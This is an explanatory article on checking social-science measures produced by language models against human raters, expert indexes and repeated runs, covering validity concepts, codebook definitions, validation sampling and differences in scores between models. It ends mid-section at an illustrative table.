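# Checking measures made by language models against human raters and established instruments

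## What it means to check a measure made by a language model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns to produce text from a huge body of existing text. Social scientists now use these models as measuring instruments. They ask a model to rate how polite a message is, how left-wing a senator is, or how free the press was in some country in some year, and they treat the rating as data. Checking such a measure mostly means comparing the model's ratings with people's ratings, a questionnaire, an expert index, or an official record. Psychologists worked out the logic of that comparison in the 1950s for tests of personality and ability, and most of it applies to language models too.

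*GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer 2026) describes GABRIEL, a software package that sends every text in a collection to one of OpenAI's GPT models with the same question, such as "How populist is the rhetoric in this speech?", and records an answer from 0 (absent) to 100 (full expression). Among the paper's sample passages from State of the Union addresses, a call to abolish political action committees scores 82 for populism, Harry Truman's remarks on the fears of the masters of the Kremlin score 45, and Ulysses Grant's list of the past century's inventions scores 1.

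Suppose a political scientist scores ten thousand speeches this way and uses a regression, a statistical procedure that estimates how one quantity changes with others, to test whether politicians sound more populist when unemployment rises. The regression handles the scores like any other column of numbers, so it would still produce an estimate if the model had scored anger or opposition to the sitting government instead of populism, or had recognized the speaker and given the score that commentators would expect.

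### Constructs, correlations and two kinds of validity

Populism is a construct, an abstract thing that a measure tries to capture but nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", and the definition extends easily to speeches and countries. They were concerned with cases where there is no accepted standard to check a test against. A test that predicts whether trainees will finish a course can be checked against who finishes, but there is nothing so definite for a test of anxiety or a populism score.

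The usual check is to have people rate a few hundred of the same speeches and to calculate the correlation between their ratings and the model's. Each rating is first converted to its distance from the average of its set, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). The correlation, written r, is the average of the products of the two distances for each speech. It lies between −1 and 1. It is near 1 when the speeches that people rate well above their average are also rated well above the model's average, and near 0 when the two sets of ratings do not rise and fall together. The correlation ignores differences in level and spread between the two sets. If people give three speeches 0, 20 and 80 and the model gives them 30, 40 and 70, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model gave 30 to a speech with no populism.

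Jung, Chatterley and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this problem in *Populism Meets AI*. They adapted the material that trains human coders to grade speeches for populism from 0 to 2 and put it into the prompts of several models. Each model then graded 12 speeches from the United Kingdom, Turkey and Montenegro five times. GPT-5, with its reasoning effort set high, reached a correlation of 0.974 with the average human grade. But most of the models graded speeches that belonged near zero too high and the most populist ones too low. The sample was also very small, and the British and Montenegrin speeches clustered near zero, so the 0.974 probably shows mainly that GPT-5 can tell a strongly populist speech from one with almost no populism.

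Even a solid correlation doesn't establish what the scores measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic aspiration instead. They then imagine that the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of the students' tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which should correlate with a measure of aspiration. The case for anxiety rests on all these results together, including the weak correlations.

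*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) classifies evidence of agreement between two measures by how similar their methods are. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, while agreement between methods as different as possible is evidence of validity. Campbell and Fiske saw these as the ends of a continuum. Sending the same prompt to the same model twice is at the reliability end, and comparing the model with trained human readers is much closer to the validity end. Researchers call agreement between separate measures of the same construct convergent validity.

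A measure can easily be reliable without being very valid. Five runs of Llama 4 Scout, one of the weaker models that Jung and colleagues tried, agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But the model's scores correlated with the human grades at only 0.61. An unreliable measure can't be very valid, because scores that vary at random can't track anything closely. *From Traces to Measures* (Simons, Wong and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends that researchers ask the model several versions of a question and check whether the answers are consistent before comparing them with anything else. How much more evidence a study needs depends on what it claims. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) asks for basic reliability and accuracy when a researcher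 uses a model to code text, and for far more when a researcher claims that the model itself has a personality.

Campbell and Fiske also required that a measure not correlate too highly with measures of different things, a property called discriminant validity. If a model's populism scores rise and fall almost exactly with its anger scores, any finding the political scientist draws from them about the ten thousand speeches is about anger. Campbell and Fiske cite old ratings of teachers in which intelligence and voice quality correlated 0.63, which is implausibly high. The likely cause was a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every separate rating. Variation that comes from how something was measured, rather than from the thing itself, is called method variance. Campbell and Fiske's matrix exposes it by comparing measurements of several traits, each made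 with several methods. Ratings are an obvious place to look for method variance when a model scores one speech on ten attributes in a single answer.

It is unclear whether a human reader counts as a different method from a language model, since both work from the same transcript and the model learned from what people wrote. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) treats agreement with human coders as evidence of reliability only. It discusses a study in which ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction, and the researchers knew independently whether the daters had exchanged contact details. The model's scores correlated 0.21 to 0.35 with the raters' scores, but both correlated only about 0.12 with whether the daters had exchanged details. According to Pita, both the model and the raters interpreted negation as rejection, when in these conversations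 it weakly predicted attraction. This is one study with low correlations, and exchanging contact details is an imperfect sign of attraction, but it shows how two raters can agree by sharing a mistake. Pita's label is stricter than common usage, and it seems fair to count agreement with people as convergent evidence, though weaker than agreement between two independent methods.

Human raters can also be less accurate than the measure being checked. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rated an easygoing patient as "rigid" largely because the patient had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A crude test of rigidity that disagreed with this psychiatrist might well have been right. When two measures of one construct fail to correlate, the correlation doesn't show which measure is wrong, or whether the construct was badly defined. Simons and colleagues apply this reasoning to language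 models, arguing that a good score should correlate with human ratings but that researchers should not treat those ratings as the truth the score must reproduce.

### What the model has to go on

How reassuring a good correlation should be depends on what the prompt contained. In the populism case, the model scores a supplied text, the speech. A skeptic can read the same text and judge the score, or delete the speaker's name and run the prompt again.

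A model can score a named entity using only what it has retained from its training data. Asirvatham and colleagues also gave GPT models just a country and a year, such as the United States in 1823, without any newspapers or statutes, and asked them to rate features like freedom of the press. They compared the ratings with Varieties of Democracy, a dataset for which several experts, typically five to ten, code each country and year.

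Researchers can also have a model estimate how people would rate a word or phrase. Psychologists have long collected such ratings from volunteers, asking how pleasant or concrete a word is. In a similar toy example from the documentation for OpenAI's *GABRIEL*, the model receives only the names of four dishes, including pumpkin pie and cornbread, and rates how savory, sweet and tangy each one is. Since the prompt doesn't describe a particular pie, the sensible standard for the pumpkin pie ratings is the average rating that people who have eaten it would give.

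Recall is the biggest threat when a model scores named entities. If the prompt supplies a speech, the model's training data may already include that speech and commentary on it, but a researcher can avoid this by using speeches from after the training cut-off, the date when the training data ends. If the prompt contains only a country and a year, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Varieties of Democracy publishes its scores online, and much of the history and reporting that its experts know is online too. A high correlation with those scores might therefore mean that the model combined what it had learned about the country and reached the same conclusion as the experts. It might equally mean contamination, where the experts' own scores were in the training data, and the correlation would look the same. Word ratings share some of this problem because psychologists publish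 them too, but a researcher can always invent a phrase that nobody has rated, which isn't possible when the model is scoring the American press of 1823.

### How the practice spread

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) reports an early, widely cited test of GPT-3.5, a model that later ones have long surpassed. The researchers took 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of which their research assistants had already labeled for an earlier project, for example by whether a tweet concerned content moderation. ChatGPT and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then labeled the texts from the same written instructions. ChatGPT's labels matched the assistants' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers' did. Each ChatGPT label cost about a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of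 the price of a crowd worker's.

Those 25 points cover only texts on which both assistants had agreed, which leaves out many of the hard cases. The study also reports that two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91 to 97% of the time, depending on the setting for randomness, against 79% for two trained assistants. This compares a program's agreement with itself to the agreement between two different people, and in Campbell and Fiske's terms the ChatGPT figure is purely a measure of reliability. Gilardi and colleagues did consider whether ChatGPT had memorized the tweets. They added tweets from January 2023, which it was unlikely to have memorized, and its accuracy in picking out relevant tweets fell to 59%, from 70% on the older ones. They attributed the drop to a prompt that gave no examples of tweets about suspended users, and they saw no sign that memorization was a major issue.

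Another early study, *Towards Coding Social Science Datasets with Language Models* (2023), compared GPT-3 with two intensively trained coders who had marked short survey answers as populist or not. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers and found that a large fraction recommended labeling by model without rigorous validation, while 8 argued against it. About three quarters of the studies used only English text. In the 2026 Methods Lecture of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of American economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) taught economists how to draw inferences from data that AI systems generate.

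### What published studies check

*Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) audited what researchers do. It started with 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025 in five leading journals, including *PNAS*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and the *American Political Science Review*. It kept those in which researchers had prompted a language model for a number or category that stood for a social concept. This left 27 papers with 50 measurement tasks, 47 of which involved labeling or coding data. A search of three sociology journals was also carried out, but no papers there met this criterion.

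Convergent validity was by far the most common check. In 39 of the 50 tasks (38 in the paper's own chart), the researchers compared the model's output with another measure of the same construct. They reported no validation for 8 tasks across 6 papers. Of the other 42 tasks, 28 had evidence on only one aspect of validity. In one paper, the researchers used a model to label headlines for four concepts but validated only the one most important to their argument.

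Further checks can be simple. Desai and colleagues imagine a model that codes survey answers for how safe people feel in their neighborhood. Agreement with the researchers' own coding would be convergent evidence. For discriminant evidence, they would see how the model codes answers that criticize the neighborhood without mentioning safety. They would also check whether the scores correlate with having working street lamps, and whether the scores cover both traffic and crime if the definition of safety includes both.

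The audit is small, and prestigious journals may not be typical. Two coders divided the papers between them, and one then reviewed the other's half, so the counts are not based on two independent readings of every paper. Counting aspects of validity also treats a careful comparison with expert labels the same as a casual one. But the main finding hardly depends on these details, because 39 tasks fall on one side and only a few on the other.

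More careful comparison would not remove the authors' chief worry. They warn that relying on comparison alone risks "laundering past poor conceptualizations and measurement choices into future systems". Suppose the coders behind a populism dataset had marked every attack on the rich as populist. A model that agrees with them repeats their error, and looks sounder the more closely it agrees. Another team may then use that model's scores as the standard for the next model. A written definition would give someone a chance to notice the error, but in 29 of the 50 tasks the researchers had not tried to define their concept and referred to it by a single word or short phrase.

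Cronbach and Meehl gave the thermometer as an example of a measure that people came to trust more than the standard they first checked it against. People first took it seriously because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. They came to trust it over their own skin because different observers got the same reading, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same point on its scale, and the kinetic theory eventually explained why heat makes mercury expand. More comparisons with how hot things felt could not have provided this evidence.

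## Choosing what to compare the model with

Researchers must decide what counts as a protest before they can check whether a language model has counted protests correctly. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared the definitions in four codebooks, which are documents that define categories and give rules for assigning texts to them. ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence and protest, requires at least three participants and excludes violent protests, online protests and labor strikes. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, has no minimum size and includes violent and online protests, but it leaves out strikes because it lacks the resources to code them. CAMEO, a scheme behind several machine-coded datasets, classifies strikes as protests but classifies a demonstration in favor of a policy as diplomatic cooperation.

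A report that angry youths smashed the windows of businesses could therefore count as a protest for the Consortium but not for ACLED. Both labels are correct, since the two projects collect data for different purposes. But a researcher who prompts a model with one definition and checks it against labels made under the other will count correct answers as errors.

### Writing the definition

Halterman and Keith distinguish three levels of definition: the bare word, a dictionary entry suitable for almost any use, and a definition written for one study, with rules for what to include and exclude. Desai and colleagues found no real definition for 29 of 50 tasks, dictionary-style definitions in the prompts for 7, and inclusion and exclusion rules in the prompts for only 4. In one task, the model had to answer 1 or 0 to whether a post was offensive, and the prompt didn't explain what "offensive"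 covered.

Research assistants used to make this kind of neglect difficult. They would soon ask whether strikes count, or how many people must turn up, if they were given only the word "protest". A model usually returns a plausible label without any clarifying questions, a problem Halterman and Keith call silent failure.

A good codebook entry can be short. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, reformatted the codebook of a dataset on political violence in Pakistan so that both people and models could use it. Its entry for riots defines a riot as a violent clash between two or more sizable groups, or an informally assembled crowd that becomes violent, and clarifies that neither group can be a state force. The entry also includes a near miss, in which a mob beat police officers who had raided a gambling den. That incident belongs under "violent political demonstration" because the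 police were involved. The near miss is probably the most useful part of the entry, since most readers would call the incident a riot.

One way to test whether a codebook is complete is to give it to two experts who can't consult each other or its author. If they disagree often, something is missing. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a codebook that sorts politicians' statements about European Union summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or merely describes. The original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Much of the definition was probably in conventions that the original coders worked out together and never wrote down, and a model can't learn those from the codebook either.

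Tai and Li found one of the gaps by reading the statements that the model had got wrong. One rule classed statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, while another allowed a speaker to claim credit for future actions. They reworded the first rule to cover only statements that credit no specific actor. On statements set aside for testing, the model's average F1 rose from 0.651 to 0.679. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the texts in a category and wrongly adds few others. The gain is small. It shows that the model can now reproduce the human labels more closely, but Tai and Li caution that it doesn't prove the new rule captures credit claiming any better.

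Other researchers can copy their procedure with little effort. For each common kind of error, a researcher reads five to ten affected texts and decides whether the model misapplied a clear rule, the rule was unclear, the human label was wrong, or the codebook doesn't cover the case. Only unclear rules need rewording. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, also found that clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among people and between people and models.

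### Does the model use the definition?

A model may ignore a researcher's carefully written definition. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith tested this by adding a rule that a category did not apply to any document that discussed an elephant, and a sentence about elephants to some documents. A model that follows its instructions should change its answer only when both the rule and the elephants are present. The two models they tested did poorly. One of them also labeled a call for more education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook entry for welfare included the sentence "This category excludes education."

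Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, moved each definition to a different label, as if a codebook defined "rally" with the words that normally define "march". On American protest reports, the model Mistral-7B used the labels' original meanings 55.8% of the time and the supplied definitions 10.75% of the time. Fine-tuning the models on human-labeled examples made them more accurate on the ordinary task, but also more likely to use the original meanings. It clearly increased their use of the supplied definitions in only one of six combinations of model and dataset, by about two percentage points.

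These models are small and old, with seven or eight billion parameters, and the swap is a strange task for any reader. Definitions do help even models of this size. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four of them classify what one political actor did to another. In their scheme, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, staging one is a protest and ending one is a concession, so a model can't choose the right label from the words "hunger strike" alone. Average F1 was 0.457 with only the category names, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with added examples and rules for easily confused cases.

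Such models most likely start from the everyday meaning of a word and let the definition adjust it somewhat. Newer models may adjust further, and a researcher can test this by including texts on which the definition and everyday usage disagree. If the definition excludes strikes, the sample should include some. A sample of only peaceful marches would produce high agreement whether or not the model had used the definition. Desai and colleagues argue that a precise definition is worth writing even when it doesn't go into the prompt, because its main purpose is to let someone check the result.

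### What each comparison is evidence of

The most direct way to check whether a model applied the codebook is to compare its labels with those of trained readers who applied it to the same texts. But human coding is expensive. Developing the CAMEO codebook alone took about six months, with three to six people involved at various times. Halterman and Keith imagine a traditional researcher who spends a year getting a grant, six months on the codebook and six more on the labels. They also imagine a thriftier one, who still has to understand the concept but spends two weeks on the codebook, labels a random sample in a day and uses a model to label the rest for $10.

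Experts may also know things that aren't in the text. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026), the researchers' own summary of their study in the *American Journal of Political Science*, reports that models' scores of party manifestos on six policy issues typically correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with expert surveys. An expert who places a party on immigration can draw on how it voted and whom it governed with, as well as on its manifesto. The correlations are therefore good evidence that the scores track where parties stand, but weaker evidence that the models read the manifestos correctly, because a model that recognized a party could have used its reputation.

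Crowd workers cost far less, and they are a sensible choice when the construct is how ordinary people react, such as how rude a message seems to them. They are less suited to applying a long codebook. Nakamura and colleagues took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers label them under identical instructions. The crowd workers agreed with the students substantially less than the models did. The students were the paper's authors, and they had drafted the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, which may have made the instructions easier for models to follow. Still, when a model agrees poorly with crowd labels, errors by the crowd workers could easily be the reason.

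An established index or set of published ratings costs almost nothing and lets a researcher compare thousands of cases. Agreement with it shows that the model roughly reproduces the answers the field already accepts, including any mistakes in them. But the researcher has to accept somebody else's definition, and the scores may be in the model's training data. For ratings of words, *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing the model with human ratings of the same property, ideally from more than one set. In the paper's example, a model's estimates of English words' familiarity had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, and 0.9 after fine-tuning.

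Older text software is the weakest common choice. LIWC, the best known, counts the words in a text that appear on prepared lists, such as a list of positive emotion words. It can count the "happy" in "not happy" as positive, and it misses a complaint that uses no listed word. Desai and colleagues found 8 tasks in which researchers used an off-the-shelf tool of this kind as the standard. In 6 of them, the researchers had not checked the tool on their own material. Researchers who built or customized a tool always checked it.

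Suppose the model's scores correlate 0.7 with the software's, and the software's scores correlate 0.5 with the quality that the researcher cares about. The model's own correlation with that quality could then be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97, which is 0.7 × 0.5 plus or minus the square root of (1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.5²). If nobody has checked the software, even the 0.5 is unknown. Disagreement between the model and the software is just as hard to interpret, because a model that handles negation correctly should give different scores from a program that doesn't.

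Recorded outcomes, such as whether the speed daters exchanged contact details, have the advantage of not depending on a reader's judgment. But outcomes have many causes, so even an excellent measure of attraction might predict them poorly. Questionnaires about the writer have a similar problem and often agree only loosely with scores based on the writer's text.

The right comparison depends on what the researcher plans to claim. A researcher describing what speeches contain should compare the model with trained readers of speeches, but one describing what politicians believe needs some evidence from outside the speeches. If the budget allows only one comparison, it should probably be with a few hundred careful human labels, since these also reveal problems with the definition of the concept being measured.

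### Collecting human ratings

Human ratings are a trustworthy standard only if they were collected carefully. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith reread 50 protest reports from the Crowd Counting Consortium's data and judged that 10% had the wrong human label. Tai and Li found different labels on nearly identical Pakistani news reports about security forces destroying suspected militants' houses. A model that applies a consistent rule can't match both labels.

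At least two people should rate each text, because with only one, there is no way to tell how much the labels depend on the rater. Desai and colleagues recommend a formal codebook, training, and a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. They also recommend that raters discuss disagreements to refine the concept, but this can conflict with the need for independent ratings. If two raters talk through every hard case, their final agreement is weak evidence that the codebook works. Nakamura and colleagues allowed no discussion, because it might have produced shared interpretations that the models would not have access to.

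A reasonable compromise is to hold the discussions during a pilot, write every decision into the codebook, and then have the raters label new texts alone. Researchers should report the raters' agreement from before they settled their differences. Raters should not see the model's answer, because someone asked to confirm a plausible score will be inclined to accept it. They should have the same instructions and material as the model. If they can read the whole conversation and the model gets only one message, some of the disagreement will come from the missing context. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, note that a researcher who fundamentally changes the instructions while improving a prompt may need to have people label the texts again.

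The written record should cover who the raters were, how they were trained, what they saw and how they resolved disagreements, and should keep each rater's original labels. Many published studies don't do this. Desai and colleagues found that researchers often left out the raters' expertise and, for 6 tasks across 5 papers, did not report how well raters agreed. Other papers reported only low or moderate agreement but still used the labels as the standard.

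### Drawing the validation sample

The texts that people label should be a random sample of the collection the model will score. Good results on other texts, or on another category, are a poor substitute. Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4, since surpassed by newer models, repeat 27 labeling tasks from published studies, and its F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. On two tasks that used the same political speeches, it scored 0.26 and 0.81. Pangakis and Wolken got their data from password-protected archives or directly from the original researchers, to reduce the chance that GPT-4 had memorized the labels. Newly collected ratings protect better against memorization.

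A random sample also has to be large enough to contain examples of what the study measures. Desai and colleagues mention a case in which researchers had human labels for 50 posts out of 68,000. Suppose 2% of the posts, or 1,360, are threats. A random sample of 50 would contain one threat on average, and would have about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of containing none. In that case, a model that never labeled anything a threat would agree with the human raters on every post. If the sample contained one threat, the model would appear to find either all threats or none. The researchers would have to label 2,500 posts to get 50 threats on average. The rarest category in Pangakis and Wolken's tasks made up only 0.04% of the texts, so even 1,000 random texts would contain fewer than one example on average.

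The usual solution is to oversample, which means labeling more of the texts likely to belong to the rare category and correcting for it afterward. Say the model has flagged 2,000 of the 68,000 posts as threats. The researchers label 200 of these and 200 of the other 66,000, choosing at random within each group. Each flagged post in the sample then stands for 10 posts, and each unflagged one stands for 330. Suppose people find 120 real threats among the flagged posts and 2 among the unflagged. Without weights, the model seems to have caught 120 of 122 threats, or 98%. With weights, the 120 stand for 1,200 threats and the 2 stand for 660, so the model caught only about 65%. That estimate is uncertain because the 660 rests on two posts, and labeling more of the unflagged group would make it more reliable. If the researchers had labeled only flagged posts, they could not have estimated how many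 threats the model missed.

When a study has several categories, the researcher can set a minimum number of texts for each. Tai and Li aimed for about 100 texts per category in their final test, but smaller samples were enough to find the weak categories. When they repeatedly drew 20 texts per category from the Pakistani data, the same category was the weakest in 96% of the draws.

Texts used to improve the prompt can't also provide the final test. Suppose a researcher tries ten prompts on 50 texts, and each would be right 80% of the time in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 88% on those texts, and the extra 8 points will be luck. The inflation is smaller when the prompts tend to fail on the same texts, but it doesn't disappear. Desai and colleagues found 9 tasks in which researchers had refined their prompts by informal trial and error against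 reference data.

Pangakis and Wolken avoided this by tuning each prompt on 250 labeled texts and testing it on 1,000 others. Tuning improved the results only marginally, so someone with few labels should probably save most of them for the test. If a researcher changes the codebook because of errors in the test set, those texts become tuning data, and the researcher needs new ones to get an unbiased final figure.

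## Testing whether the model's scores are repeatable

Before collecting human labels, a researcher can have the model score the same texts twice and check whether the scores match. If they often don't, the scores can't agree closely with even perfect human labels. Each score combines a stable part and random error. Reliability is the stable part's share of the variation in the scores, and the correlation between two runs estimates it. Random error doesn't correlate with anything else, so the correlation with even an error-free reference can't exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40, whose highest observable correlation is √0.40, or about 0.63. The Big Five Inventory-2, a good questionnaire for people, has a reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 when people retake it after eight weeks.

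Repeatable scores can still be inaccurate, as Llama 4 Scout's populism grades were. In a pilot test reported in *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026), researchers ran several models ten times on 100 items for each of two tasks. With one of the prompts for the second task, Llama 3.3 gave identical answers in all ten runs, but only 31% were correct.

Scores can change when a researcher resends the same request, rewords the prompt, switches to another company's model, or moves to a newer version. To separate these effects, the researcher can change one thing at a time and score the same few hundred texts. Resending the same request comes first, because the variation it shows is also present in every other comparison.

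### Running the same request again

A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable word, but tiny rounding differences can still change an answer, and they depend on which other requests the company's computers are handling at the time. Scores may therefore not repeat at temperature 0, although researchers often choose it on the assumption that they will. Many current models don't let users set the temperature.

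Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent identical requests to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two online services. Each request asked whether the public documents for a blood glucose meter satisfied one item of official American guidance, and the possible labels were "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine". Suzuki sent each of the 70 requests five times on each of two days. In 12 of the 14 combinations of model and service, at least one request received different labels when repeated. On the first day, the number of requests with inconsistent labels ranged from 0 to 18, depending on the combination.

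Eight of the 14 combinations rejected temperature 0, and Google's four accepted the setting but ignored it. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that ran at 0, still changed its label on 4 of the 70 requests through Anthropic's service, but on none through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label all five times within each day, but one or two of its labels differed between the days, which a test on a single day would have missed. The quoted evidence was less stable than the labels. Through Anthropic's service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 requests and cited different passages on 23, which matters to anyone who plans to read the model's reasons as well as its scores.

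Suzuki removed the variation by running an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on dedicated hardware with software that keeps each answer independent of other requests. All 700 answers to the same 70 requests then repeated to the last character. With that feature off and eight requests arriving at once, labels changed on 5 of the 70. Suzuki's company built the system, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the result yet.

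A model can produce similar totals in two runs while changing its decisions on individual items. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 records twice to decide which belonged in a literature review. The first run found 261 of the 316 records that belonged, and the second found 262. But 29 of the 316 turned up in only one run, and the runs disagreed on 94 records overall, or 8.3%. Researchers who study individual senators will notice this kind of variation, even though it may never show up in the overall share of speeches that are populist.

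Five runs are enough for a pilot, as long as the researcher doesn't draw strong conclusions about any one text. A text that gets a certain label 80% of the time will get it in all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Over a few hundred texts, though, five runs spread across different days give a decent estimate of how often labels change.

Averaging repeated runs makes scores more consistent but improves accuracy much less, because a model that misreads a text will usually misread it the same way next time. *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models* (Wang and Wang, 2025) found the gain in consistency with 50 runs of older OpenAI models on finance and accounting tasks. In the peer review pilot, the majority answer from ten runs was more accurate than a single run in only 14 of 64 combinations of model, prompt and task, and the average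 gain was below 0.3 percentage points.

### Rewording the prompt

Researchers measuring the same thing will almost never write the same prompt. To test how much the wording affects the ratings, Asirvatham and colleagues had GPT rewrite their standard rating prompt in 100 different styles. One version had 32 words, another had 563 words of mock-archaic English, and a third was written like a careless text message. They used each version to rate 300 passages from State of the Union addresses on ten attributes, and correlated the ratings with those from the standard prompt. The average correlation ranged from 0.76 for isolationism to 0.98 for focus on foreign policy, and was 0.93 for populism. Very short prompts did about as well as long ones.

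They then kept the prompt fixed and tried 100 wordings of each attribute's definition, this time comparing the ratings with those made from the attribute's name alone. The average correlations ranged from 0.64 for anger toward the other party to 0.99 for foreign policy, with populism at 0.83. Asirvatham and colleagues suggest that anger had the lowest correlation because few passages express it. When most scores are near zero, a few changed ratings can lower the correlation substantially.

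These results suggest that researchers don't need to worry much about phrasing when the concept is familiar. But the test varied the wording within one company's model, so it doesn't show whether other companies' models would behave the same way. The first author works at OpenAI, which also funded the research. A prompt that raised every score also wouldn't show up in the correlations, and a few prompts that did badly could be hidden in an average over 100.

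Anyone can run a smaller version of this test with five to ten paraphrases that keep the definition's meaning. If scores vary no more across paraphrases than across reruns with the same wording, wording isn't a problem. If one attribute's scores vary much more than the others', its definition probably needs revising, or the sample contains too few texts that express it.

### Switching to another company's model

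The largest differences appear when researchers change the model itself. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score the question-and-answer sections of 1,946 earnings calls, in which executives of large American companies discuss their latest results with financial analysts. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, each scored every call at temperature 0 with identical prompts. The thirteen measures included sentiment, uncertainty, climate risk, political risk, how clearly management answered, and several aspects of corporate culture.

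Boustanifar and Mansouri compared the models in pairs using the rank correlation, which is 1 when two models put the calls in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.52. It was highest for sentiment, at 0.85, followed by innovation at 0.76, and was only 0.32 for integrity.

The lowest average correlation between models, 0.23, was for what should have been the easiest task. Each model had to count specific items, such as names, places, dates and sums of money, and divide the count by the number of words in the text. The median count of specific items ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The models' word totals ranged from about a tenth of the true figure to more than twice it. According to its output, DeepSeek's model calculated its total by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the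 true word counts, the average correlation rose to 0.47. Part of this disagreement is easy to avoid, since any ordinary program can count words.

The political risk scores had a different problem. The models from Anthropic and Alibaba scored more than 99% of the calls exactly zero, while the other five scored 12% to 42% of them above zero. On one call, executives of the retailer Best Buy discussed the effect of import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored the call 0.75 and cited the tariffs. Alibaba's scored it 0.00, although its written justification also mentioned them. Boustanifar and Mansouri attribute the difference to the models' implicit definitions of political risk, but their prompt lists tariffs as an example, so the zero looks more like a failure to apply the definition. They excluded Anthropic's and Alibaba's political risk scores from the analysis. Including them would probably have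 lowered the average of 0.52.

They also split the variation in scores into three parts. On average, 34.4% came from differences between transcripts on which the models agreed. Another 33.4% came from some models scoring consistently higher or lower than others. The remaining 32.2% was residual, meaning that a model scored a particular call unusually high or low. The transcripts accounted for 74% of the variation for sentiment, but 13% for integrity and 4% for the counting task. Each model scored each call only once per measure, so the residual mixes real differences in how the models read a call with variation between runs of the same model.

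The confidence the models reported did not predict where they would agree. They reported a confidence of exactly 0.80 for about 30% of all scores, and when both models in a pair were relatively confident, their average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.48. Financial analysts and investors did not disagree afterward about the calls that the models scored differently, which suggests the disagreement came mostly from the models rather than from ambiguous answers by executives.

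Agreement with older word-counting measures was weak. The seven models' sentiment scores agreed well with one another, but their average had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with a standard financial dictionary. The correlation was 0.56 for corporate culture and 0.13 for management clarity. A researcher who replaces the dictionary with a model is therefore working with a different variable, though these figures don't show which measure is at fault.

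Boustanifar and Mansouri then ran the same regression with each model's scores to test whether a call's score was related to the company's stock return around the call, after accounting for general market movements. For all seven models, a sentiment score one standard deviation higher went with a clearly higher return, by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. An uncertainty score one standard deviation higher went with a return 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points lower, again for all seven. Results varied more between models on other measures. Climate risk had a statistically significant relationship with returns only when scored by Alibaba's model, and management clarity only when scored by Meta's.

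In Boustanifar and Mansouri's estimates, the sign of the effect differed between models for some of the thirteen measures, but no measure had statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Most of the estimates that changed sign were close to zero, where some sign changes are expected. These results support a milder conclusion than their claim that three researchers using different models could report a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect for the same construct. The more realistic danger is that one researcher reports a finding that another, using a different model, wouldn't have found.

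### Stable rankings and stable levels

Two models can rank speeches in the same order from least to most populist and still give them different scores. In this invented example, three models score four speeches from 0 to 100.

| Speech | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Second | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Third | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Fourth | 40 | 70 | 20 |
| Average | 25 | 55 | 25 |

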